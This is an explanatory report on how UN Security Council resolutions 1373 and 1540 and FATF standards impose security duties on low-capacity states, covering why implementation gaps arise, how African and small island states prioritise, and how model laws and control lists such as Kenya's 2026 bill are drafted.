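# Implementation gaps when universal security duties fall on low-capacity states

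## Universal security duties and the states that struggle to carry them out

A universal security duty is a rule from an international body that requires every state to act at home to prevent a threat that crosses borders. Treaties bind only the governments that join them, but since the attacks of 11 September 2001 the UN Security Council has ordered all states to criminalise and suppress terrorism and, later, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, makes overlapping demands on banks, courts and police. The same duties apply to states with very different capacities, such as Germany and Malawi.

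Universal security duties apply to every state, but not every state has the means to carry them out. A low-capacity state is short of the staff, money, skills or territorial control needed to fulfil a duty, whatever its intentions. The implementation gap is the difference between what the duty requires and what the state does in practice.

### What the Security Council requires

Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*. Paragraph 1 requires every state to make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts, to freeze without delay the assets of people who commit or help with such acts, and to forbid anyone on its territory to make money or financial services available to them. Paragraph 2 covers most other security functions. States must deny terrorists support and safe haven, warn other states, prosecute offenders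 under laws that treat terrorism as a serious crime, help with foreign investigations, and stop terrorists from travelling, which requires effective border controls and identity papers that are hard to forge. The resolution does not define terrorism.

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors the resolution. Its expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), assesses states by reviewing documents and, where the host government agrees, visiting the country. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do*, the Council renewed CTED's mandate for three years in December 2025.

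Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not every paragraph of a resolution is a decision. As Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis in the 2007 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, paragraphs in which the Council "decides" create obligations and the rest are recommendations. Paragraphs 1 and 2 of resolution 1373 are decisions. The Council only "calls upon" states to exchange operational information, join the anti-terrorism conventions, screen asylum seekers and report within 90 days.

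The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* applied the same method to weapons of mass destruction. The older treaties on these weapons dealt mainly with transfers between states, and the exposure in 2003 of a private supply network under the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had shown how much they left out. The Council therefore targeted the "non-state actor", meaning any person or body that acts without a state's lawful authority. The definition covers for-profit dealers as well as terrorists. The resolution's core is three paragraphs, all of them decisions.

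| Paragraph | What every state must do | What that takes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, move or use these weapons or their means of delivery | Restraint by the state's own agencies |
| 2 | Adopt and enforce effective laws that forbid non-state actors these activities, as well as attempts, complicity and financing | Drafters, time in parliament, police and prosecutors |
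| 3(a) | Account for and secure weapons and related materials in production, use, storage and transport | A register of who holds what, and inspectors to check it |
| 3(b) | Protect them physically | Guards, locks and alarms at plants, laboratories and stores |
| 3(c) | Run border controls and law enforcement against illicit trafficking and brokering | Customs officers who can recognise a sensitive item, and legal powers over middlemen |
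| 3(d) | Control export, transit, transshipment and re-export, along with the finance and transport behind them; check end users; punish violations | A licensing office, technical experts, and working links with banks and shippers |

Brokering means arranging a deal between a buyer and a seller in other countries, often without handling the goods. Transshipment means moving goods from one carrier to another partway to their destination. Both can take place in a state that makes no sensitive goods.

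Paragraph 1 mainly requires governments to refrain from action, which costs little. Paragraph 2 requires them to pass legislation, and some member states objected that the Council was giving orders to their legislatures. Paragraph 3 is the most expensive to carry out. Ahlström wrote that its requirements could seem totally unrealistic for many developing countries because they lacked the resources.

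The provisions that would make the work easier are less binding. The Council calls upon states to draw up control lists "when necessary", although customs officers without a list have little idea what to stop. It invites states that can help to offer assistance. The resolution therefore obliges poor states to control their trade without obliging rich states to pay for it. The Council requests reports rather than requiring them. It also sets no test for the "appropriate" and "effective" measures it demands, so each government judges its own.

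Many governments disliked the procedure more than the aim. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, the Council had usually responded to a particular threat in a particular situation. With this resolution, its 15 members were legislating for 191 states. Ahlström found nothing in the Charter that clearly put the resolution beyond the Council's powers. He left open whether such legislation works, and noted that the Council had provided no sanctions for states that fail to comply.

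### FATF: no legal force, but consequences

By contrast, FATF's standards, the FATF Recommendations, are not treaty law, and the member governments say in FATF's *Mandate* (2019) that they do not intend to create any legal rights or obligations. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* (2015), a legal commentary on the previous mandate, adds that the organisation has no binding founding instrument either.

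The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on peer review and publicity, rather than law, to get countries to follow its Recommendations. Members commit to applying the Recommendations and undergoing "mutual evaluations", peer reviews that cover both their laws and the results, and FATF publishes the reports. Nine regional bodies conduct the same reviews in most other countries. FATF also identifies jurisdictions with serious deficiencies and coordinates action on them, partly through the grey list, its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

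Most low-capacity states have had little say in these rules. The FATF plenary adopts standards by consensus, and in 2019 South Africa was its only African member state, though the regional bodies attend as associate members. FATF also assesses how states carry out the financial provisions of Security Council resolutions, so a failure to freeze terrorist assets can count against a state in a FATF review, even though resolution 1373 sets no penalty for it.

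### The weakest-link argument

The argument for imposing security duties on every state is that security is only as good as its worst-guarded point. FATF's ministers apply this reasoning in the 2019 mandate, warning that the financiers of weapons programmes exploit lax laws or weak oversight in some countries. The 1540 Committee, which oversees resolution 1540, made the same argument in 2006 in response to states that saw no need for controls because they held no sensitive goods. It warned that without uniform implementation, some territories might become "proliferation pathways".

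The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the idea its standard form. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how separate contributions add up to a public good, a benefit open to everyone whether or not they paid. Write *x*ᵢ for what member *i* contributes and *X* for the amount that all enjoy:

- in the ordinary case, *X* is the sum of the *x*ᵢ;
- under the weakest-link rule, *X* = min(*x*ᵢ), as with a chain;
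- under the best-shot rule, *X* = max(*x*ᵢ), as with a race for a vaccine, where one success serves everybody.

Suppose five states run controls of strength 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1. Under the weakest-link rule, all five have security of 1. Raising a rich state's controls from 8 to 9 adds nothing, while raising the poor state's from 1 to 2 doubles everyone's security. Under the best-shot rule, the poor state's effort would not matter, so the others would have no reason to ask for it.

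Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributors undersupply a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good, and a best-shot good more. When the lowest effort sets the result, no member can rely on a neighbour's effort to replace its own. But that incentive only affects members that could contribute more. A state that contributes little because it lacks the capacity to do more is not free-riding, and its richer neighbours may do better to pay for its controls than to improve their own. The argument therefore supports funding the weakest state at least as strongly as it supports imposing duties on it.

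When applied to security, the weakest-link rule also depends on the unstated premise that the threat will move to the weakest state. A chain breaks at its weakest link because the load pulls on every link at once, but a smuggler or a terrorist has to find the weak state, get there and be able to work there.

There is some evidence that terrorists change their attacks in response to stronger security. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) report that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, skyjackings dropped steeply over the next three years while other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger defences at US embassies led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats outside them. These are changes of method and target, however. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler are more tentative about whether attacks move from better-protected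 to less-protected countries, which the premise requires.

Other evidence suggests that terrorists and criminals do not move to the very weakest states. Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, traces the belief that these states are the weakest links in global security through US policy under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and finds it too sweeping. In intercepted messages, Al Qaeda's operatives in Somalia in the early 1990s complained of how hard it was to raise funds, communicate and move about in a collapsed state. Criminals also need banks, telephones and transport. Both terrorists and criminals tend to prefer countries that function but are corrupt.

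The two sets of findings fit together if offenders consider both how hard it is to get past a state's controls and how hard it is to operate there at all. Weak controls make a state easier to enter, but a lack of ports, banks and basic order makes it harder to use, and sometimes this matters more. The exposed states are then those with poor controls and enough infrastructure to be useful. Patrick wrote chiefly about war-torn countries and American security, which leaves open the case of a poor, peaceful state with a busy port. He does give the example of Guinea-Bissau, which was unstable but not at war, and which Latin American cartels used to move cocaine to Europe. This suggests that such places do attract traffickers.

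### Three causes of a gap

An implementation gap can exist because a state cannot act, will not act, or reasonably ranks other things first. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation*, Gahlaut (2019) drew on 12 years of discussions with more than 2,000 officials from about 60 countries and concluded that ignorance is no longer the main obstacle, since most governments understand what the resolution requires.

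Some states cannot carry out their security duties because they lack guidance on how to proceed and in what order, face a civil war, or have no legal framework for security measures of any kind. Others are unwilling. Gahlaut reports that officials tacitly admit that leaders use complaints about the resolution's vagueness or legitimacy as an excuse when they do not want to act or want to resist a particular donor.

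The remaining cause is competing needs, which are easy to mistake for bad faith. A finance minister who pays nurses before funding an office to license centrifuge parts, in a country where nobody makes or ships them, is doing her job, not defying the Security Council. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how little help states get in setting priorities. Requirements from treaties, resolutions and export-control regimes overlap, every part of resolution 1540 ostensibly has equal weight, and the 1540 Committee's experts have no mandate to tell a state which part to do first. Gahlaut groups unwillingness and competing needs together as the political will to prioritise. It is useful to separate them because a government with good reasons for its priorities may change them when the facts change, while a defiant one probably won't.

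States that cannot act, states that are unwilling to, and states with other priorities look the same from outside, because none has passed the required law. An offer of money and staff to carry out the duty may tell them apart. A state that could not act will probably use the offer, and an unwilling one will stall. A state with other priorities may well accept, run the new office while the donor pays, and close it when the funding ends.

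### Managing non-compliance or punishing it

Scholars of international law and politics have argued since the 1990s over why states break rules. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial account in *On Compliance* (1993). They argue that governments mostly intend to keep their agreements and usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, their capacity is limited, or social and economic change takes time. The Chayeses therefore recommend clarifying the rules, making performance visible, talking through disputes, and supplying expertise and money. They consider sanctions costly and say they seldom address the cause of the failure.

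George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied with the enforcement account in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that high rates of compliance prove little, because governments tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. The important measure is an agreement's depth, the difference between what a state does under it and what it would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalty needed to deter it.

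Both accounts are about treaties, and neither neatly fits a duty that the Council imposes. The managerial account assumes that states intend to comply, but that assumption is weaker for a state that never signed resolution 1540. The resolution also demands a large change from a state with no export controls and carries no penalty, so the enforcement account predicts a wide gap in implementation. The managerial account predicts the same gap because capacity is thin and the wording is vague, so the gap alone cannot show which account is right. How states respond to help or to growing pressure is better evidence.

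The managerial remedy is to provide trainers, model laws and time, while the enforcement remedy is to impose a penalty, or withdraw a benefit, large enough to outweigh what the state saves by neglecting the duty. Penalties harm a state that lacks capacity without helping it comply, and training does little to make an unwilling state act. Where a government has put other needs first, pressure may well change its priorities, but the government then has to cut funding for something else. A donor can instead tie the duty to something the government already wants, and the Stimson Center calls assistance with clear developmental benefits a promising approach. Another option is for the bodies that set the duty to reduce what it requires.

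Somebody has to judge progress, and laws are easier to count than results. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2012), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, describes isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of working institutions without gaining their function. A government can pass an export-control act, name a licensing authority and satisfy its reviewers even if nobody ever applies for a licence. Its officials need not intend to deceive anyone. The 1540 Committee's 2006 review, as Ahlström describes it, may show this pattern, since dozens of states reported licensing systems for sensitive trade but few reported penalties or enforcement. Some of them may have enforced more than they reported.

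A poor or small state takes on these duties in a rough order. It decides how much of a scarce budget to give an imposed duty and writes the law, often from a foreign template. It then has to police the goods and deals that pass through its territory and enforce UN sanctions. Next, it reports to the UN, receives visits and surveys from UN experts, and undergoes an FATF evaluation, where a bad result can lead to the grey list. At some point it asks for help. States with no AI industry would go through the same sequence again if governments extended to them duties to control the chips and models behind the most capable AI systems.

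## Deciding how much priority an imposed duty deserves

A government given a new security duty must first decide how much to spend on it. For resolution 1540, much of the debate over that choice has come from Africa, where very few states can produce weapons-related materials.

### The case for a low priority

Most African governments that have commented on Resolution 1540 support its aim but give implementing it much lower priority than HIV/AIDS, armed conflict and small arms. Jean du Preez and Dominique Dye, in their chapter on Africa in Scheinman's *Implementing Resolution 1540* (2008), found this in the reports that 19 African states had sent to the 1540 Committee by January 2008. At an open Security Council meeting in February 2007, the Congo's delegate called small arms the more legitimate concern for Africans, because they threaten people's daily existence and are the terrorists' main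 weapon. Eritrea told the Committee that it had no specific non-proliferation laws mainly because its border dispute with Ethiopia preoccupied the government.

The order of concerns had changed little some 15 years later. After expert review in late 2022, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the South African Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, published a joint policy paper titled *Resolution 1540 and the African Continental Free Trade Area*. It lists small arms, drug trafficking, terrorism and illicit financial flows as more immediate problems for African governments.

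A low priority also makes sense because other countries get most of the benefit. In an invented example, an office that licenses and inspects sensitive trade costs a poor state $500,000 a year and prevents an average of $2 million of harm, 5 per cent of which would have fallen at home. The world gains a net $1.5 million, but the state pays $500,000 for $100,000 of protection. Its finance minister has good reason to refuse unless somebody else provides the other $400,000 or the office also does something the country needs.

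This argument is stronger for some states than for others. In Scheinman's volume, du Preez and Dye sorted African states by risk. They identified eight because of their past nuclear, chemical or biological activities and 24 more because traffickers might move goods through them, which leaves 21 of the 53 with little reason to hurry. The evidence of transit risk was mostly indirect. They listed Angola because cocaine passes through it, Tanzania because of its heroin and cocaine traffic and its busy port, and Madagascar because nobody adequately monitors its coast of more than 3,000 miles. A drug route shows that smugglers can get through a country, but not that anyone wants to send weapons parts through it.

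Giving the duty a low priority is much harder to defend where dangerous material is already present. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Sub-Saharan Africa 1540 Reporting* (2015), thieves took eight rods of enriched uranium fuel from a research reactor in Kinshasa in 1997, and seven were still missing when the overview appeared.

### Reasons to act anyway

Peter Burian, who chaired the 1540 Committee from 2006 to 2008, made the opposite case to 25 African delegations in Accra in 2006. According to Scheinman's volume, he reminded them that terrorists had already struck Kenya and Tanzania, warned that more civilian nuclear programmes would give private groups more chances to obtain material, and argued that better border controls would also help against small arms. Du Preez and Dye add that after a major attack anywhere, trade costs rise, tourism falls, and stricter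 immigration rules in rich countries can reduce the money that migrants send home. They also expect foreign investment to increase in states that are seen to comply.

Some of these reasons are better than others. The bombers who struck the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 used conventional explosives, so those attacks are a stronger reason to carry out the counter-terrorism duties in resolution 1373 than to license centrifuge parts. A distant attack does real economic damage to a poor state, but that state's own controls can help prevent it only if the weapon or its parts pass through its territory, so the strength of this reason depends on how likely transit is. An investor that wants to import controlled equipment may well care about a country's export laws, but a hotel chain or a coffee buyer probably doesn't.

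UNODA and SAIIA give an example that matters more locally. Since at least mid-2017, the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab has made explosives from chemicals that miners, builders and farmers also use. States exported large quantities of toxic dual-use chemicals, including some that no known industry needed, without effective checks on who would use them and for what. The bombs are conventional, so the resolution does not cover them. But its paragraph 3(d) requires checks on end users, which in this case would protect people in East Africa.

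### The complaint that the Council legislated for absent states

In 2004, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, cautioned against letting the Council define what laws member states must pass. South Africa went further in its report to the 1540 Committee, saying it would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests. Benin tied the duty to disarmament in its report, asking states with weapons of mass destruction to eliminate or reduce them. Scheinman's volume also records a similar complaint from Indonesia's foreign minister, Hassan Wirayuda, who in 2007 accused the United States of promoting a regional forum on non-proliferation at the expense of disarmament.

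The Council's counter-terrorism resolutions have drawn the same criticism. For *Counterterrorism and the United Nations Security Council Since 9/11*, Rosand, Millar and Chowdhury Fink (2022) drew on interviews, surveys and 14 events with more than 500 participants. They found that Council members draft these resolutions with little or no input from other states, and that the obligations have no expiry date. The resolutions reflect their drafters' fears, chiefly of transnational groups, but local armed groups can be the greater danger in the Sahel and in East and Southern Africa.

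The African Union wrote a model counter-terrorism law and helped set up joint intelligence centres, as the Council wished. Over the same 20 years, terrorist threats in Africa grew and diversified. Rosand and colleagues accept that this has many causes, so it doesn't prove that the Council's priorities made the threats worse. But it weakens the claim that governments make their citizens safer by following those priorities.

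Supporters of the resolutions can reply that much of the opposition has faded. Rosand and colleagues say that unease about the Council as a "global legislator" largely eased after the Islamic State group emerged, because nearly every government then felt threatened. More states co-sponsored resolution 2178, the Council's 2014 measure on foreign terrorist fighters, than any earlier resolution except one.

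The aim of resolution 1540 also had wider support than the Council's 15 votes suggest. Richard Cupitt, then the US State Department's coordinator for the resolution, described its origins in a 2014 issue of *The 1540 Compass*, published by the Center for International Trade & Security. He noted that the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, had already adopted a resolution on terrorists and these weapons in January 2003, on India's initiative. South Africa's ambassador, Baso Sangqu, later chaired the 1540 Committee in 2011 and 2012. He called the risk "a danger for all States", though he also complained of slow progress on disarmament.

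This counters the suspicion that only rich countries wanted the resolution. But it did not give absent states a say in the wording, and even some elected Council members told Rosand and colleagues that they had too little part in drafting. The surge of support for resolution 2178 also fits the argument for a low priority, because it came when governments felt the threat at home.

### Allowing for differences between states

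As a remedy, South Africa suggested at the 2007 Council meeting that the Council differentiate between states according to their capabilities. Ghana's delegate said that even satisfactory implementation everywhere would probably take years, if not decades. In 2016 the Council moved some way towards differentiation in resolution 2325, which asked the 1540 Committee to take account of the "specificity" of states, meaning their differing circumstances.

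The request concerned the Committee's work and did not change the duties. The Committee still uses one matrix, a table of 228 fields, to record the measures that each state has taken. According to UNODA and SAIIA, a field can hold a cross for a recorded measure, a question mark or a blank, so the matrix has no way to show that a state has little reason to take a measure. For African states, the Committee's 2022 review recorded 24 per cent of the required measures for securing materials and 27 per cent of those for border and export controls, both below the world average. These figures do not distinguish a state that leaves a chemical plant unguarded from one that has no plant.

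Local needs in the Pacific can differ greatly from the Council's list. A 2003 US government report, cited in Scheinman's volume, counted 1,854 sealed radioactive sources in use in the South Pacific. Resolution 1540 sets no explicit duties on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An island government may be sensible to secure its hospital sources first, even though the resolution does not clearly require it.

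Help designed for such states has been slow to arrive. UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's 1540 unit presented donors in Paris with a proposal for small island states, tailored to their geography, economies and institutions. In June, nearly ten years after resolution 2325, regional coordinators were still exploring cooperation and support for the proposal.

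### Making the duty useful at home

The "dual-benefit" approach ties work on Resolution 1540 to something the country already wants. In a study quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Stimson Center and the Stanley Foundation named public health, small-arms control and economic development as possible gains.

UNODA and SAIIA apply the idea to the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to build a single market of 1.3 billion people, under which trading began in January 2021. Their reasoning runs as follows:

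- The agreement should increase trade within Africa by 40 per cent, with the fastest growth in industrial goods such as chemicals, medicines, vehicles and metals.
- More of the goods that cross African borders will then have both civilian and military uses, and importers will have to show that they can prevent diversion.
- States with working controls will look like safer trading partners, and the same border checks will catch counterfeit medicines and farm chemicals.
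- The agreement already obliges its members to cooperate on customs, so officials could add common control lists and training to work that is under way.

The agreement also allows for these controls. Its protocol on goods says that nothing in it prevents a state from meeting its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security.

The argument's weak point is its evidence. The 40 per cent is a forecast for the whole trade agreement, and UNODA and SAIIA do not estimate how much of it would depend on 1540 controls. They describe benefits the controls could bring, but give no before-and-after comparison from any port or border post. Badly run controls can also delay trade, which is why UNODA and SAIIA insist that they must not hinder legitimate commerce. The European Union and the US government, which both want these controls in place, paid for the paper. That is no reason to reject its argument,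 but a finance minister would want to see clearance times, seizures and customs revenue before and after a reform.

The approach is likely to work better for some tasks than others. Patrol boats, cargo records and honest customs officers help against guns, drugs and weapons parts alike. Recognising a valve that belongs in a chemical weapons plant takes specialist training, which does little to stop a shipment of rifles. In Scheinman's volume, du Preez and Dye doubt that border controls built to stop small arms and drugs are enough to stop nuclear, chemical or biological materials.

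In public health, meeting a local need can also improve security. Nisreen Al-Hmoud's survey of laboratories in the Middle East and North Africa, published in the Center for International Trade & Security's journal, includes a high-containment laboratory at a Karachi hospital that is mainly for diagnosing tuberculosis, and another in Ramallah that cultures tuberculosis and other dangerous microbes. Doctors need these laboratories to keep microbes from escaping, and securing the laboratories also makes the microbes harder to steal.

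### How local ownership would show

Local ownership means that a government treats the work as its own and would continue it without outside money. Speeches and workshop attendance are weak evidence of it. Better signs would be a line in the national budget, a lead agency that can make other agencies act, and laws that officials use for local purposes, such as prosecuting somebody who diverts farm chemicals to a bomb-maker.

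In a 2014 article in the Center for International Trade & Security's journal, Noël Stott and Amelia Broodryk of South Africa's Institute for Security Studies argued that outsiders underrated African ownership. They said that a missing report did not prove neglect and that a careful late report was worth more than a superficial early one. They described "buy-in" as a process a country has to go through, along with fitting the rules to local culture and turning them into policy and law. At a workshop in Pretoria in November 2012, officials from 36 African states concluded that Africans should drive the work and connect it to national development.

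Al-Hmoud, writing about the Middle East and North Africa in the same issue, wanted private foundations to fund regional networks in order to counter the impression that foreign governments were in charge. That might improve trust, but the work would still have no line in any national budget.

The choice of lead agency gives some firmer evidence. UNODA and SAIIA counted 32 African states that had named a national contact point for the resolution, and almost 70 per cent of the contacts were in foreign or defence ministries. This is common elsewhere too, but UNODA and SAIIA want transport, trade, agriculture and industry involved as well. UNODA's June 2026 list of contacts shows the same pattern in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Haiti's contact was a first secretary at its UN mission in New York, while the Marshall Islands named the secretary of its foreign affairs and trade ministry and asked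 for copies to go to five other officials of the ministry and its missions. A small government has good reason to let diplomats handle UN correspondence, but other officials have to inspect shipping containers.

### Costa Rica's national action plan

In a voluntary national action plan, a government states what it will do under the original resolution and in what order. The Council encouraged states to write these plans in resolution 1977 of 2011. Dana Perkins, a former member of the Committee's expert group, wrote in the Center for International Trade & Security's journal that eight states had shared theirs with the Committee by 2014. A plan can set the priorities that the original resolution lacks, provided that it ranks the work. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and the United States signed an agreement against nuclear smuggling in 2010 that listed 45 priority actions, leaving most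 of the ranking still to do.

Costa Rica began its plan in August 2025 with a workshop led by the Inter-American Committee against Terrorism, part of the Organization of American States. UNODA organised a second workshop with the Inter-American Committee and the 1540 Committee in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026. UNODA reports that more than 40 Costa Ricans from nearly 20 ministries and institutions took part and that the foreign ministry coordinated them. The government had chosen the priority areas, and the participants worked on turning them into measures for the plan. Staff from the delivery company DHL explained how it screens shipments and customers. Germany paid for the workshop, and the UN's local office provided the venue.

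Eugenia Gutiérrez Ruíz, a senior official at the foreign ministry, described the plan as nationally led. The range of ministries involved and the government's choice of priorities support that description, but the money and much of the organisation came from outside. This is normal for a workshop, though it leaves open who will pay for the inspectors. UNODA presented the process as a model for other states, although it had helped to run the workshop and the plan was still in draft. In its June 2026 account, UNODA mentions no adopted text, no national budget for the measures and no agency in charge of carrying them out. The three contacts that Costa Rica listed in the same issue all worked at the foreign ministry.

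## Writing the law with model laws and templates

Customs officers need a statute, not just a national action plan, to give them the power to open a container. In a small state, the few justice ministry drafters who would write that statute also write the tax bills, the election rules and the cabinet's other legislation. Several international bodies therefore supply model laws, which are draft statutes that a state can adapt and enact. These save much of the drafting, but a good deal of work remains before anyone can apply for a licence or be imprisoned for trading without one.

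### From the duty to the penalty

In common-law countries, courts generally do not enforce a treaty or a Security Council resolution against a private person until parliament passes an act. Some civil-law countries treat a treaty as domestic law once they ratify it, but their prosecutors still need a national law that sets a punishment.

A Kenyan bill shows the steps that follow. The government published it in March 2026, and the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo reproduces it as *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026). It covers conventional arms as well as the trade controls in paragraph 3(d) of resolution 1540.

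| Step | What somebody has to write | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which agency decides, and who sits on it | A committee of 14, chaired by the internal security ministry, with a secretariat of seconded officials |
| Statute | Prohibitions, search powers, appeals | 54 clauses |
| Control list | The goods that need a licence | A schedule that takes up most of the text |
| Regulations | Fees, forms, record-keeping, storage rules | Left to the minister |
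| Licence form | What an exporter must disclose | Left to the regulations |
| Penalty | A maximum for each offence | Up to 20 million shillings, ten years in prison or both for trading without a licence |

The steps depend on one another. The bill bans unlicensed trade in listed goods and requires traders to apply "in the prescribed form", but the form will not exist until the minister makes regulations. The minister also chooses when the act takes effect, and can sensibly wait until the forms are ready or delay it for years.

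Ten of the 54 clauses amend Kenya's existing acts on firearms, explosives, nuclear regulation, pharmacy, mining, fertilisers and pest control. No model law can supply these clauses, because writing them requires reading the country's own laws and finding where the new committee's powers conflict with those of an existing board. This work is easy to skip and takes an experienced drafter.

### What the templates supply

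The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the International Monetary Fund and the Commonwealth Secretariat have jointly published model provisions on money laundering and terrorist financing for common-law countries. The provisions contain wording for the offences, the checks that banks must make on customers, a financial intelligence unit to receive reports of suspicious transactions, and the confiscation of criminal property. A state that uses them still has to set the penalties, fit the powers to its constitution, and find and pay the unit's staff.

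VERTIC, a non-profit organisation in London, works on biological and nuclear duties. Besides offering sample legislation, it compares a state's existing laws with what the treaties and resolution 1540 require and helps officials draft a bill. The government must still choose a lead ministry and get the bill through parliament.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, also reviews draft laws clause by clause. Its staff did this for six states in the year to July 2025, according to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). They check each draft against seven "initial measures" that every member needs, even one with no chemical industry to declare: definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over citizens abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national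 authority to deal with the OPCW.

States had less to work from on export controls. According to the WTO, Resolution 1540 does not prescribe specific trade measures. The 1540 Committee's *Experience shared for the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2008) lists examples of national practice but expressly does not endorse any of them. The Committee approved its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls, in September 2025, 21 years after the resolution. The guide relates to paragraph 3(d) of the resolution, according to the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Under the Council's mandate, such guides are documents that states "could take into consideration". A ministry can cite the guide when it asks for money or a place in the legislative programme, but it must still write a statute that its own courts will apply.

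Other bodies had met part of this need by then. The OSCE's *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540* says that no single model of export control can suit such different legal systems, and lists elements that any system needs, beginning with a clear legal basis. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026) offers a method, developed from the European Union's assistance projects, for drafting and reviewing a trade-control system. A method is easier to adapt to local law than a finished text, but using it takes more skilled labour, which a small justice ministry lacks.

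### Many drafts, fewer laws

The chemical weapons figures are a good test of whether a lack of draft legal text holds states back, because the convention has been in force since 1997 and the OPCW has offered drafting help for much of that time.

| Reported by members of the convention | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| Law covering all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
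| No law, or no information | 47 | 27 |

That leaves 63 of the 193 members without a complete law. The OPCW's regional lists show drafts for 59 of them, all but Andorra, Eritrea, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda. Some drafts have not advanced for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and are starting again.

The OPCW's account of the reasons fits this pattern. Governments give other business priority, elections bring in ministers who have never heard of the convention, agencies disagree, and the official following the bill moves to another job. Only "a few countries" report that they lack the expertise to draft a bill. A shortage of drafters may well contribute to the other delays, since an overworked office puts low-priority bills aside. But another model text would do little for a state whose bill is already written. The OPCW seems to have reached the same conclusion. It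 ran a programme to persuade four senior decision-makers from one state that the law mattered, and advised the delegation on how to argue for the bill.

These figures come from governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and its staff generally carried forward the old entry for the rest. Nine of the 27 states with no recorded law replied. Several governments told the OPCW that they had no complete overview of their own laws on the subject, sometimes because ministries changed rules without informing the national authority.

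The figures also do not match a simple ranking of states by capacity. Burundi, the Central African Republic, Sudan and Yemen have laws covering all the initial measures. Iceland's laws cover only some of them, and Barbados and the Bahamas have no such laws on record, so wealth does not ensure that a state legislates. A state at war can pass a complete act but have little prospect of enforcing it across its territory.

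The subject of a law affects whether states enact it, as Southeast Asia shows. UNODA reported after a legal forum in Manila in March 2026 that six of ASEAN's eleven members had enacted export-control laws. In the OPCW's lists, all eleven have some chemical weapons law, and eight have a complete one. Export control covers far more goods and affects ordinary trade, so it has more opponents and needs more ministries to agree. These governments also chose to join the chemical convention, and its permanent staff writes to them every year about the missing clauses.

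### A long list or a short reference

Suppose an island state with a common-law system, one busy port and four legislative drafters wants to control strategic trade, meaning trade in arms and in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It could copy a full act and a full control list, as Kenya's bill largely does for the list. Or it could use what lawyers call adoption by reference, passing an act of about a dozen clauses that bans unlicensed export, transit, transshipment and brokering of anything on another authority's list, names the customs service as the licensing office and sets the penalties.

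| | Full act with its own list | Short act with a list by reference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to write it | Months of work, plus technical advice on the list | Weeks, mostly spent checking existing laws |
| Staff to run it | A committee, a secretariat and inspectors, if the state copies them too | A few customs officers and an outside technical adviser |
| Updating | Somebody must notice each foreign change and copy it | Automatic, or by a short notice adopting the new edition |
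| Main legal risk | The list falls out of date or contains copying errors | A court objects that a foreign body is defining a local crime |

The long list's greatest weakness is that it is hard to keep up to date. The UK Government's *Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025) has editions dated 20 May and 16 December of that year. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) changes from time to time to follow the export-control regimes, the groups of supplier states that agree what to control. Australia belongs to those groups but the island does not, so it would be copying decisions that it had no part in and might not hear about.

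A copied list can also contain leftovers from its foreign source. Kenya's schedule uses the European Union's numbering, cites a directive of the old European Economic Community, and includes the entry "Not used since 2019", which marks a gap in the original list. The schedule is still usable, and the shared numbering helps because officials and freight companies elsewhere already know the codes. Kenya's minister could also amend the list by a notice in the official gazette, without going back to parliament. Malaysia's trade ministry added controls by directive in July and August 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Group's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Such a power is useful only if an official has time to follow the changes.

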